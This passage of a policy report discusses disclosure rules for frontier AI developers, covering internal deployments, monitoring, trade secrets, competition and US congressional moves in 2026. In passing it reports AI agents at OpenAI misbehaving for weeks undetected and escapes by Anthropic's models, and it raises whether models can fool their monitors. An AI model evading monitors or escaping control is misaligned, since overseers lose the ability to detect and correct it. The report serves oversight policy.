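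The report says it is not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. Doctors could link smoking to cancer by studying smokers, and academics could build their own climate models, but outsiders can't study an AI model that exists only inside a company. The case for compulsory disclosure is therefore stronger in AI than it was for tobacco. But a rule that names a particular AI test might be out of date within a year, whereas a seat belt rule stays useful for decades.

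Developers often keep their most capable models for internal use before any release, and may use them to help build the next ones. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use, and the EU's code of practice asks for a description of how they use their models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither specifies what the account should contain. They propose questions about the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, including:

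- How long do the models work without human direction?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Has the company tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors?
- Who has access, and which uses are forbidden?

Developers would also report scores on a few tests of AI research ability after each major update, or every 90 days if that came sooner. Charnock and colleagues concede that the best models may soon score too high on these tests for the results to be informative. The questions about human review and monitoring should stay informative for longer. They are also more relevant to what went wrong at OpenAI, where agents misbehaved for weeks before the company understood what was happening.

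### Secrets and rivals

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of a monitoring system could help a hacker or a misbehaving model evade it. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish only summaries and give the details to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements. This protects the secrets, but the public then has to trust the experts, as readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic already must.

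Bommasani and colleagues answer several other objections. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use, so sharing it should cost little. Facts that competitors already know can safely be made public, and commercially sensitive ones can go to the government if it keeps them secure. American courts are also more likely to uphold a disclosure rule against a free-speech challenge if it demands plain facts and isn't unduly burdensome. These answers are good for released models but less convincing for internal ones, since a rival may not know that an internal model exists.

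The report also argues that outside testing can draw on thousands of willing people. That is true for models the public can use, and it is a reason to legally protect researchers whom companies might otherwise ban or sue for testing those models. But there is still a shortage of people who could assess an unreleased model from inside a company, and companies choose whom to admit.

Competition makes all of this harder. A developer that stops training to investigate an accident gives its rivals time to catch up. Nuclear operators could support inspection by INPO partly because they competed less and an accident at one plant threatened them all. A national law that applied to every developer would remove most of the disadvantage within that country, but developers abroad could still benefit from the delay. Public disclosure can also intensify competition. Charnock and colleagues warn that if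 a company revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal research, competitors might feel pressure to do the same, so they favour giving such figures to regulators privately.

### What Congress was considering

Congress had not enacted any of these models for AI by early December 2026, though interest had grown quickly since the summer. On 10 September, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* described reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill, largely because of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Five days later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

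Campaigners wanted more than access by invitation. In a letter published by ARI (2026) on 16 September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen called the companies' voluntary commitments a step forward but said they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". The coalition asked the Senate to require independent audits, have the government set binding safety standards, and avoid replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. If a weaker federal law cancelled SB 53, that would be a real loss.

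On 19 November, 26 members of the House launched an AI safety caucus, citing the Hugging Face attack and similar escapes by Anthropic's models. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes the participation of seven Republicans as notable because the White House had steadfastly opposed regulating AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and any other bill from this Congress will lapse if they do not pass by January 2027.
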